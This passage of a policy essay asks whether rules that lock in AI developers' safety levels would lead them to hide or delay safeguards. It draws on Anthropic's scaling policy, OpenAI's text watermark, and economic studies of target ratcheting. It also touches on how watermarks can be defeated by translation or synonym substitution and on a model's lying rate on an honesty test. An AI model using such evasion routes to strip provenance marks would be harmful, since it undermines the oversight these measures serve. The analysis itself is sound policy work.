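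There is less evidence about staff and investors. Karnofsky thinks that companies improve largely because some of their employees believe in the work, and that competitors then try to match whatever they can see. Gallagher cites a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that investors who fund multibillion-dollar training runs will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. Hermle and Leicht infer this from incentives, and don't measure how investors have reacted to any particular safeguard.

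Fear of costly lawsuits could discourage developers from hiding safety capacity but still leave them a reason to delay improvements. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, describes a growing number of wrongful-death suits alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm. If a developer had a finished safeguard and didn't use it, the claimants' lawyers might obtain the internal records and ask why. A developer that never built the safeguard would have fewer such records to explain.

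### How much outsiders can see

Outsiders can learn a lot about many deployed safeguards by testing them. Researchers can attack a model's filters and count how often they fail, and customers notice when a filter becomes stricter. Other safeguards are invisible from outside. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the watermark leaves a pattern in the model's choice of words that only someone with a secret key can detect. Users also can't see how a company protects its models from theft. They know Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its network because the company has disclosed it.

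Research know-how is easier to keep secret, but competitors often make the same discoveries. Anthropic based its watermark on a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024, and traces the general approach to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. OpenAI developed its own watermark. A regulator could have learned that watermarking was possible without hearing it from OpenAI. As in the car cases, staying silent protects a company only if nobody else shows that the same thing is possible.

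Internal test results are probably the easiest to conceal. In February 2026, Google released an updated version of its Deep Think reasoning mode, which scored 84.6 percent on an abstract reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports that when the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google first said the older model's evaluations applied, and later said it had run additional ones confirming that the updated version was safe to launch. Outsiders could not verify this, and a regulator would have the same difficulty finding out how many additional dangerous requests a stricter filter would block, and how many harmless ones.

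Outsiders can roughly estimate how many people a developer employs and how much computing power it has, but not how much of either it could move to safety work, and its own managers may not know either. Karnofsky describes the work Anthropic had to do to make its models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. Engineers had to build filters into the production systems and keep their running costs low, while other staff had to handle customers' complaints and work with partners who offer the models on their own platforms. Many of these people had other priorities, and he believes the company would not have reached the same level of protection without something very much like its published policy.

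If he is right, Anthropic found out what it could do by trying, and had not been hiding this capacity. Bhaskar's worker similarly learns how hard a job is only by doing it. A developer has to make some effort before it has anything to hide, and a rule that discourages that effort also keeps the developer itself from learning what it could do.

Delaying a safety improvement is harder to detect than hiding one, because a finished but unused safeguard leaves behind test results, a prototype and staff who know about it. If nobody has started to build the safeguard, there is almost no evidence to find, and its absence looks the same whether the developer feared it would become a permanent duty or never thought of it.

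### What fixed commitments did at Anthropic

Many people inside and outside Anthropic treated its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as hard to reverse. From 2023, the policy set out which safeguards a model would need once it reached certain dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic would pause if those safeguards were not ready. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in a revision that Karnofsky led.

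One of Karnofsky's reasons was that some requirements were out of reach. It was generally understood that Anthropic would need protection against theft by state-backed attackers at the higher levels of capability. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

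He also thought the policy distorted the company's judgement of its own models. Finding that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could have badly damaged the business, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not, or that the safeguards would be strong enough in time. Karnofsky felt this pressure, but he doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

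This pressure works in the opposite direction from a ratchet effect. Anthropic's duties depended on how dangerous its models were, so it had reason to understate the danger and overstate its safeguards. A non-regression rule would instead give a developer reason to understate its safeguards, because its duties would depend on how good they had been. Karnofsky's account is evidence that a burdensome consequence can distort what a developer reports, but it doesn't suggest that Anthropic had better safeguards than it admitted.

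The account is more informative about delay. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, but Karnofsky spent about a year pushing for this revision. He objects that people treated any loosening as dishonourable, and writes that if he had thought of future changes that way at the start, he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version. This is the irreversibility effect applied to promises, with public disapproval rather than a legal rule making them hard to reverse.

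Anthropic has similarly delayed committing to outside reviews without delaying the practice itself. When it published the new policy, it was already arranging an outside review of its current risk report, a document that assesses the dangers of its models. The policy requires such reviews only when models reach a very high level of capability. Karnofsky explains that the company has little experience with them and might regret an earlier commitment if it could not find a suitable reviewer.

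Commitments also made the company work harder on safety. Its researchers prioritized "constitutional classifiers", filters that help a model resist jailbreaks, largely because the policy created pressure for strong protection. Karnofsky adds that staff who consider loosening a safeguard often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next public report, and he welcomes this. A non-regression rule would also discourage loosening safeguards, but it would not create pressure to develop stronger ones, because it sets no goal to work towards.

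Karnofsky was defending Anthropic's decision to loosen its commitments, which he had led and critics considered a broken promise, so he had reason to stress the drawbacks of rigid ones. But the Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. These changes show how much developers value being able to withdraw a promise.

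Just before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its requirements and kept its fuller promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which remained voluntary. Gallagher describes the legal framework as significantly thinner, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards for them, and sees it as an attempt to minimise the company's commitments. This resembles the expected response to a rule that protects promises, since a developer can promise less and still do as much. But the fuller policy was public, so Anthropic was not concealing what it could do. California's law also lets a developer change its framework later, so Anthropic could have wanted a modest legal document simply to avoid fines.

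### OpenAI's unreleased watermark

OpenAI's text watermark is a harder case because the company had a safety measure ready and did not use it. In August 2024, The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the watermark and a tool to detect it had been ready for about a year. OpenAI was divided over releasing them, which seemed responsible but could hurt its business.

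The survey result explains part of OpenAI's hesitation, but the company also had technical and social objections. *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in 2024 that users could defeat the watermark by translating the text or having another model rewrite it. OpenAI also worried about stigmatising non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT to write in English. Hamamoto's article is a consultancy's summary, but Information Age also mentions the risk of circumvention as the reported reason.

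All of these reasons would remain even if every government promised never to require a watermark. Hamamoto's account also implies that OpenAI itself had disclosed the tool by May 2024, so the company withheld the tool from use without hiding that watermarking was possible.

Holding the watermark back did not prevent regulation either. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to mark AI-generated text so that machines can recognise it. This requirement took effect in August 2026, and systems already on the market have until December 2 to comply, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*. On October 5, OpenAI announced that it would begin watermarking text from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, in the EU. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* presents this as a response to the Act and describes text watermarking as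 an early technology with significant limitations.

OpenAI published a technical paper on textGrain, the system behind the new watermark, and claims that it matched or exceeded the other methods tested, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU*. OpenAI also plans to make the technology open source, according to Engadget. A company trying to keep other governments from requiring watermarks would be unlikely to give them a working example.

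OpenAI's published test results are harder to interpret. Desmarais reports in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules* that the detector recognised about 95 percent of watermarked passages of roughly 300 words, but only about 80 percent of passages half as long. In another test, replacing a tenth of the words with synonyms reduced detection from 92 to 66 percent, and replacing up to a quarter reduced it to 17 percent.

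The law has no clear benchmark for how well a watermark must work, so a developer could gain by making watermarking look difficult. But these results also fit OpenAI's earlier explanation that the watermark is easy to remove. Other researchers could check the results if OpenAI releases the code as planned.

OpenAI will apply the watermark by default only in the European Union, though developers elsewhere can turn it on for some models. Anthropic applies its own worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it by region. A company worried about losing users would limit its watermark to Europe, because its competitors face the same duty there but not everywhere else. A company might also do this for fear that a worldwide watermark would encourage other governments to require one. We can't infer OpenAI's motive from its choice, but ordinary reasons, such as keeping users, are enough to explain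 it.

Anyone who found an unused safeguard in a developer's laboratory would also have trouble telling why it was unused. The developer might be holding it back to avoid being required to use it later, or the safeguard might work badly and annoy customers.

### Safety work that developers publish

Several developers have published their best safety methods, which they would have kept to themselves if they greatly feared that visible safety would become compulsory. OpenAI published a paper on textGrain, and Anthropic has publicly described its constitutional classifiers. In 2025 Anthropic also published a report explaining why it believed its new safeguards met the standard in its own policy. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, found that writing it helped the company see where its protection was weakest. Publishing can therefore help the developer as well as regulators.

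The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with regularly reporting the malicious uses of its systems that it has disrupted, and Meta with explaining in more detail how it identifies risks. It also found that five leading developers had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Lawmakers had by then made the voluntary frameworks a legal duty, and this evidently did not stop developers from publishing. But the legal deadlines explain some of that activity. Methods that companies reveal without being legally required to are better evidence that they are willing to disclose.

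A developer that cared only about limiting its duties would have reason to hide some unfavourable results and publish others. It would hide a test result showing that a model is dangerous, because publishing it invites stricter rules. Anthropic has published an investigation of three real-world incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations, which is evidence against that motive. But publishing a result showing that a *safeguard* works badly could help a developer persuade regulators that they can't ask for much more.

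For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 with a safety report acknowledging that the model's safeguards might not appear to meet the standard in the company's own framework. According to Gallagher, OpenAI argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the stricter safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods. OpenAI was defending its decision to release the model and did not claim that better safeguards were impossible. The case is therefore little help in deciding whether OpenAI would hide a safeguard that worked well.

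Developers also differ widely in how much they publish. The Future of Life Institute's panel graded Anthropic B+ for sharing information, OpenAI and Google DeepMind B−, and the other six companies between D+ and D−. A company may publish little because it fears new duties or because it has little to show. The second explanation is more likely for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, where the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

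Developers published all this while they were free to withdraw most of what they adopted. The publishing is good evidence that the possibility of future laws has not stopped them from sharing safety methods, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would behave if each new safeguard became permanent as soon as they introduced it.

### The best case on each side

The strongest argument that a non-regression rule would hold developers back is that they would delay improvements if the rule locked in the levels they achieved. Many safeguards are new, and nobody knows what they will cost with the next generation of models, so developers have a reason to wait before making one permanent. The retreat from pause pledges suggests that developers take the risk of a lasting commitment seriously. Waiting is also easy, because a developer can put off starting a project without deceiving anyone.

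Companies could also add to the delay by hiding what they find. A company might find in a private test that a stronger filter costs almost nothing, but not deploy it because using it might lead the regulator to ask for more. If no competitor had discovered the same thing, the regulator might never find out.

AI developers might not hide safety capacity or delay improvements, partly because their models improve quickly. If each new model needs stronger safeguards than the last, a developer will soon exceed this year's level anyway, like the factory that improves steadily. A developer also has something to lose from an accident, unlike a Soviet manager who produced 101 units instead of 110. Its staff may refuse to withhold a useful safeguard, and its competitors may publish one. Some of its leaders may want governments to require what it already does.

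These points count more against hiding than against delay. None of the cases above shows an AI developer hiding safety capacity to limit its later duties. This is only limited reassurance, because successful hiding would leave little evidence and current laws give developers little reason to hide capacity. There is better evidence that developers are reluctant to make binding promises, both in Karnofsky's own account and in Anthropic's separate legal framework. It is reasonable to infer from the theory and from other fields that developers would also delay the safeguards themselves, but their conduct so far has not tested this.

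### Telling hiding from delay

A developer that leaves a safeguard unused may be hiding what it can do, delaying a step it couldn't reverse, or judging that the safeguard isn't worth using. These motives lead to different behaviour when circumstances change.

| Change | Hiding capacity | Waiting because the step is irreversible | Safeguard not worth its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator learns what the developer can do | Has nothing left to hide | Keeps waiting | Still declines |
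| The developer gains the right to withdraw the safeguard | May still hide it | Adopts it | Still declines |
| The future cost turns out to be low | May still hide it | Adopts it | Adopts it only if it is now worth the cost |
| The law requires the safeguard | Complies sooner than it had said it could | Complies about as fast as it had said | Complies, but only where it must |

The speed of compliance is the easiest of these to observe. An AI developer that told lawmakers a safeguard would take two years, then delivered it in two months, would raise the same suspicion as the American car makers did when they met the 1966 date for exhaust controls. But the developer might instead have moved staff from other projects once the law required the safeguard, so an investigator would need to know how much of the work was done before the law passed.

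Short trials could show how much developers value being able to drop a safeguard after trying it. Suppose a rule compared each developer's safeguards every January 1 and ignored changes in between. A developer that feared only having to keep a safeguard permanently could try one from February to November and then decide whether to keep it. A developer that wanted to hide its safety capacity from the regulator would avoid even a temporary trial, because the regulator could learn from it.

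Comparing developers might also help. If a non-regression rule applied only to companies above California's $500 million revenue threshold, researchers could check whether those companies adopted fewer voluntary improvements after the rule began, relative to companies below the threshold. But few companies of either kind are at the frontier, and the largest differ from the rest in many other ways.

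A result just inside a limit would be weak evidence that a developer was hiding safety capacity, because a company that did only what the limit required would get the same result. xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. Its Grok 4.1 Thinking model scored 49 percent, a narrow pass similar to that of the manager who delivers 101. The limit may not have constrained xAI much. According to Gallagher, a week after publishing it, the company released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent and argued that the limit did not apply.

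Internal records would be the most informative evidence. A memo advising a company not to use a finished safeguard because regulators might then require it would be direct evidence of a ratchet effect. A memo advising the company to wait until it knew how much computing power the safeguard would need on the next model would point to delay. Such records usually become public only through a lawsuit, an official investigation or an employee who reveals them.

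## Ways to weaken the ratchet

A rule can discourage developers from hiding their safety capacity by limiting how the regulator may use what it learns, or by rewarding disclosure. A developer that hides nothing but delays adopting a safeguard needs to be able to drop it if it turns out to be too expensive. Few remedies address both problems, and all of them have drawbacks.

### Fixed terms between reviews

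The Soviet menu of targets did little by itself to protect a manager from the next plan. Weitzman expected more protection from the reform's five-year terms, which let a manager keep his gains until the next review. But the costs of Chilean electricity distributors suggest that the incentive to perform weakens as the review approaches.

A regulator could avoid this by giving each improvement its own period of protection. If the distributor with the new billing system could keep its savings for four years after installing it, it would have no reason to wait for a review. The regulator would have to track each improvement separately, which is hard with a general fall in costs but easier with a distinct safety measure such as a longer testing period.

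For AI developers, a rule could leave every new safeguard voluntary for three years and then make it mandatory. A developer that raised its testing time from 20 days to 40 could go back to 20 at any point in those three years. If the extra testing costs $10 million a year and the interest rate is 10 percent, a permanent duty to do it costs $110 million in today's money if it starts now and $83 million if it starts in three years, so the delay removes only a quarter of the burden. Fixed terms therefore do more to reduce hiding than to reduce the fear of a permanent duty. They work best where a review can lower a requirement as well as raise it.

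The drawback is that the regulator has to ignore good information for a while. Several generations of models could come out in three years. Even if the regulator learned in the first year that every developer could easily manage 40 days, it would have to leave the minimum at 20. The regulator would also need an exception for emergencies, but a vague one would let officials reopen the terms whenever they liked. Naming the qualifying events in advance, such as a serious accident involving a similar model, would make the promise easier to believe.

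### Targets based on other agents' results

A principal can weaken the ratchet by basing an agent's target on other agents' results. Some governments, for example, pay each hospital the average cost of similar hospitals. If the others average $10,000 for an operation, a hospital that does it for $9,000 keeps the difference, and its own saving doesn't reduce what it receives next year.

Companies make such comparisons too. Aranda, Arellano and Davila (2013), in *Ratcheting Effect and the Role of Relative Target Setting*, studied 376 branches of a large European travel retailer between 2002 and 2006. One manager told them that "to talk about targets is to talk mainly about justice". Regional directors set the branches' sales targets without a formula, so the researchers inferred from the targets what the directors had considered.

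Each 1 percent by which a branch beat its target added about 0.73 percent to its next target. But for the same performance against target, the directors raised targets less at branches whose targets were already high for their region. For example, one branch might have a target 20 percent below the region's average sales per employee, and another a target 20 percent above it. If both beat their targets by 10 percent, the estimates imply that the first branch's target would rise by about 20 percentage points more. The journal version, *Ratcheting and the Role of Relative Target Setting* (2014), also found that supervisors used comparisons with other branches as well as a branch's own past results.

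According to IESE's *The Tao of target setting* (2015), such comparisons help supervisors avoid the ratchet effect. The study shows how directors set targets, but it does not measure whether staff held back. Directors still gave heavy weight to a branch's own results when setting its target. With an adjustment rate of 0.73 and an interest rate of 10 percent, Weitzman's formula implies that a branch would keep only 12 percent of the value of an extra sale.

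*Relative Performance Evaluation and the Ratchet Effect* (Casas-Arce, Holzhacker and colleagues, 2018) looked for withheld effort in the 354 employment-agency units. It compared well-matched groups of units, whose results tended to move together, with poorly matched groups, whose results did not. In the well-matched groups, the agency gave more weight to the peers' results and less to the unit's own. According to the W. P. Carey School of Business, managers in these groups kept working through the fourth quarter, while managers in poorly matched groups tended to slacken once they had met their targets.

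Matějka and colleagues later showed that a slow final quarter can have other causes. But the temptation to relax once a bonus is safe should exist in both kinds of group, so the difference between them is stronger evidence than the slowdown alone. The agency did not match its units at random, so the well-matched groups may have differed in other ways.

Comparing agents can also strengthen the ratchet. *Performance Comparisons and Dynamic Incentives* (Meyer and Vickers, 1997) shows that the effect of comparison depends on what the agents have in common. Suppose half of the variation in stores' sales comes from lasting differences and half from luck. If headquarters looks at one store alone, it adds half of any surprise in its sales to the store's next target.

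Now suppose all the stores share the same luck, such as bad weather, but differ in lasting ways. Comparing many stores removes the effect of the weather. A store that outsells the rest must be better, so headquarters can add the whole difference to its target. The adjustment rate rises from 0.5 to 1, and at an interest rate of 10 percent the manager's share of the bonus falls from 17 to 9 percent. If the stores instead share a lasting change, such as growing demand, and each has its own luck, the average of many stores shows the growth, and headquarters can ignore any one store's result when setting its target.

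Even a well-matched group can mislead the principal if conditions change for everyone. After a strong 2007, the employment agency set tougher targets for 2008. By 2009 the recession had deepened, and the managers were spending more than expected.

A rule for AI developers could set each company's minimum testing time at the average of the others' testing times. Suppose five developers test for 20, 20, 25, 30 and 40 days. The leader, at 40 days, would have a minimum of about 24, so it could cut its testing to 24 days if it had to. The two that test for 20 days would each have a minimum of about 29, partly because of the leader's 40. The leader could therefore raise its rivals' minimums without raising its own, which, judging by Puller's model, may be a reason to reveal what it can do.

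With only five developers, however, an agreement to stay at 20 days would keep everyone's minimum at 20. The German car makers discussed such limits for years, and Cardella and Depew's workers restricted their output again once they could communicate. The developers don't even need an agreement if all five start from the same low level, because the average gives none of them a reason to go further.

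The rule could also discourage developers from helping each other. Holzhacker, Kramer and colleagues (2018), in *Relative Target Setting and Cooperation*, found that firms rely less on peers' results when cooperation among the peers matters more. An AI developer might prefer not to publish a cheaper way to test models, because the method would help its competitors test for longer, and their better results would raise the developer's own minimum.

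Peer-based targets mainly address hidden information. They let a developer stop its own extra testing, but they don't protect it if the peer average rises beyond what it still has the resources to match.

### Rewards for going first

A principal can also pay an agent enough at the start to make up for harder terms later. But the agent has to reveal what it can do before it has received the full reward. *Turning the Ratchet* (Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei, 2025) shows when the presence of other agents will make the principal keep its promises.

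In one model, a firm deals with a very large number of agents, some of whom have low costs. The firm can bind itself only for the current period. But if it breaks a promise, everyone can see it, and agents who haven't yet revealed their costs never will.

Suppose the agents are contractors and the firm values Q units of a contractor's monthly work at 1,200√Q dollars. A unit costs an able contractor $200 and a less able one $300. If the firm doesn't know whether a contractor is able, it does best to buy 4 units for $1,200, which leaves a profit of $1,200. If it knows that the contractor is able, it can buy 9 units for $1,800 and make a profit of $1,800, so the knowledge is worth $600 a month.

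An able contractor who hides his ability makes a profit of $400 a month, because his 4 units cost him only $800. To persuade him to reveal it, the firm can offer $2,700 a month for 9 units, which gives him a profit of $900. It can't pay more than $300 a unit, because less able contractors would claim to be able, take the money and quit, so it has to spread the reward over time. At an interest rate of 1 percent a month, $900 a month for 59 months is worth about as much as $400 a month forever. After 59 months, the firm pays him only his cost.

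Whether the firm keeps this promise depends on how much it still hopes to learn. If one able contractor comes forward each month, the firm is paying the extra $900 to 59 of them at any time, so keeping its promises for another month costs $53,100. It keeps them because doing so lets it identify one more able contractor, which is worth $600 a month from then on, or $60,000 today.

Ekmekci and colleagues prove that, when both sides are very patient, the condition comes down to

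G > D × ln(R/(R − H)).

G is the firm's monthly gain from knowing that a contractor is able, and D is the monthly profit it gives up on each contractor it is still rewarding. R is the contractor's monthly rent during the reward, and H is his monthly rent if he stays hidden. In the example, the right-hand side is 900 × ln(900/500), or about $529, which is less than $600. The firm needs only one reward schedule that satisfies the condition. The result also assumes that able contractors are not too common, here fewer than two thirds.

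As in the earlier models, similar agents are the hardest to separate. If an able contractor's cost were $250 a unit, identifying one would be worth only $24,000 today, while honouring the promises for another month would cost at least about $31,000 under any schedule. The firm would break its promises, so no contractor would come forward.

The promise also fails if the firm deals with a fixed, finite group and both sides are very patient. Once the last contractor has come forward, the firm has nothing more to learn and no reason to pay him. He foresees this and does not come forward, so the firm has no reason to pay the contractor before him, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier contractor.

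This is a serious problem for AI because only a handful of companies develop the most capable models. Ekmekci and colleagues believe that the same forces still operate if the principal always needs new information, for example because technology keeps changing. Each new generation of models raises new safety questions, so a regulator that cheated developers this year might learn less from them next year. But Ekmekci and colleagues' proof does not cover a small, fixed group that keeps learning new things.

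The evidence is mostly indirect. Ekmekci and colleagues mention that the cast of *The Simpsons* accepted a large pay cut in 2011, years after proving their worth. This is consistent with a reward that fades over time, but a studio short of money might have cut their pay anyway. Strategic Finance's *Reversing the Ratchet Effect* describes research by Bol and Lill in which employees kept performing after they had met their targets if they and their managers trusted each other. This is consistent with the idea that a kept promise encourages effort, but it doesn't show that the managers kept their promises because colleagues were watching.

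A regulator could offer money, faster reviews or relief from some reporting duties to the first AI developer to demonstrate a useful safeguard. It would have to spread the reward over several years so that the developer couldn't collect it and then drop the safeguard. It would also have to publish each promised reward so that other developers could see whether the regulator had kept its word.

Such a reward mainly addresses hidden information, but it can also persuade a waiting developer to act. The company in the earlier two-period example gained 1 on average by adopting a safeguard it could never withdraw and 2 by waiting, so any reward above 1 would make it adopt the safeguard immediately. However, the public may pay for a safeguard that the developer would have introduced anyway or that a competitor was about to publish.

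### Leaving voluntary extras out of the minimum

Safe Harbor Agreements reassure landowners who might otherwise fell their pines to keep woodpeckers away. Each agreement sets a baseline, usually the birds or habitat already on the land, and lets the owner return the land to that baseline later. *Progress on the Back Forty* explains that owners can then help endangered species without bringing onerous restrictions on their land. If an owner has one colony when he signs and two more arrive, he remains responsible for only one. At 60 acres a colony, the lowest figure in the 1985 guidelines, he has to protect 60 acres instead of 180.

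Safe-harbour agreements seem to help a little. *Toward More Effective Endangered Species Regulation* (Byl, 2015) estimated that North Carolina landowners were 25 percent more likely to harvest mature pines if woodpeckers were nearby, and that a safe-harbour programme modestly slowed the loss of habitat. In a computer-based experiment, the programme left both landowners and the species better off than strict regulation did, but strong financial incentives worked best. *Perverse Incentives and Safe Harbors in the Endangered Species Act* (Byl, 2019) noted that there was little evidence on how well such programmes work, even though Congress and federal agencies wanted to rely on them more.

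If a developer promises 20 days of testing and provides 40, an AI rule could set the baseline at 20 and let the developer drop the extra days at any time, as the American state laws already do. If the rule instead set the baseline at what developers were doing on the day it took effect, they would have a reason to cut back shortly beforehand, much as a landowner might fell trees before an official counted the birds. Basing it on what they were doing at an earlier date would avoid this.

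A safe harbour gives a waiting developer the option it needs to reverse course later. It does less for a developer that is hiding something, because officials still learn from what the developer does. They may leave its minimum unchanged and still cite its 40 days as a reason to require 40 from the whole industry. To reassure such a developer, the rule would also have to restrict what officials may infer from voluntary measures.

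American courts already have a restriction like this. If a shop repairs a broken stair after a customer falls, the customer can't use the repair to prove that the shop was negligent. *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* (Justia) also bars such evidence as proof of culpable conduct, a defective product or the need for a warning. The usual argument for the rule is that people would otherwise hesitate to make things safer after an accident.

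Rule 407 protects only those who act after the harm. A 1997 committee note in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010) explains that the rule doesn't cover earlier measures, even if a company took them after designing or making the product. Suppose a developer releases a model in January and adds a filter in March. The rule stops someone the model harmed in February from using the filter to prove negligence, but it doesn't stop someone harmed in April. A developer that improves its safeguards before anyone gets hurt therefore gets no protection from the rule, even though a safety regulator would want to encourage that conduct.

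It is also uncertain how many repairs the rule causes. A company usually has good reason to prevent a second accident, whatever a court may hear about the first. Boyko and Vacca, in *Who Knew?*, consider defendants who made a repair without knowing that anyone had been injured. Fear of a lawsuit over that injury can't have discouraged them from making the repair, so the usual argument for excluding evidence of it is weaker.

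One exception to Rule 407 would be worth copying. If a defendant disputes that a precaution was feasible, the claimant may use a later repair to show that it was. An AI regulator could likewise agree to ignore a developer's voluntary measures when it sets the minimum, but still cite them if the developer claims that the same measures are impossible. A developer could then exceed its duties without the regulator using this against it, as long as it didn't misrepresent what it could do.

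Any safe harbour permits some of the backsliding that a non-regression rule is supposed to stop. A landowner can fell the trees in which two new colonies have settled, and a developer racing a competitor can cut its testing from 40 days to 20 just when the extra time matters most. If most developers improve well beyond their promises, the rule protects only a small part of what they do.

### Trial periods and exits with stated reasons

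A narrower way to allow reversal is to let a developer try a safeguard for a limited time before it counts towards the minimum. For example, the developer could allow 40 days of testing for its next model, then choose whether to keep the longer period or return to 20 days. This removes the risk of a permanent mistake, provided that the trial lasts long enough to show how burdensome the safeguard is. If the developer is worried about the burden of testing the generation after next, it will learn little from a trial on one model and may still decline to keep the longer period.

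Trials also need a limit on renewals, or a developer could call every safeguard a trial and never commit to anything. And they don't help when a developer is hiding its capacity.

Alternatively, the safeguard could count from the start, but the developer could withdraw it later for stated reasons. A stricter rule than California's could list the acceptable reasons and require evidence. These reasons might include a cost far above the forecast, too many blocked harmless requests or a better replacement. The Clean Water Act's exceptions for discharge permits work similarly.

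Giving reasons takes work and exposes the developer to criticism, so it acts as a penalty for withdrawing. The two-period example shows how large this penalty can be. In that example, the safeguard is worth 10 per period, its second-period cost is equally likely to be 6 or 20, and the company gains 2 on average by waiting.

| Charge for withdrawing | Average gain from adopting now | Company's choice | Second-period cost above which it would withdraw |
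|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | Adopts now | 10 |
| 5 | 3.5 | Adopts now | 15 |
| 9 | 1.5 | Waits | 19 |
| Withdrawal forbidden | 1 | Waits | None |

A moderate charge discourages the company from dropping the safeguard when its cost rises slightly, and the company is still willing to adopt early. If the charge exceeds 8, the company prefers to wait.

But if the public also gains 15 per period, as before, it would want the company to keep the safeguard even at a cost of 20. Getting the company to keep it would take a charge of at least 10, and with a charge that high the company wouldn't adopt the safeguard in the first place. So no charge in this example can secure both early adoption and permanent protection.

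A subsidy can weaken the ratchet. If the government forbids withdrawal but pays the company 10 whenever the cost turns out to be 20, the company loses nothing in that case. It gains 6 on average, as much as if it were free to withdraw, so it adopts the safeguard at once and keeps it. The government pays 5 on average. The public gains 7.5 on average compared with free withdrawal, because it always receives its 15 in the second period instead of only half the time.

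The subsidy works only if the government can tell a cost of 20 from a cost of 6. The company knows its own cost and would collect an extra 10 by exaggerating it, so the subsidy addresses irreversibility but brings back the problem of hidden information. An auditor with access to the company's accounts could check the claim, but the government might then also learn how little it would cost the company to do more.
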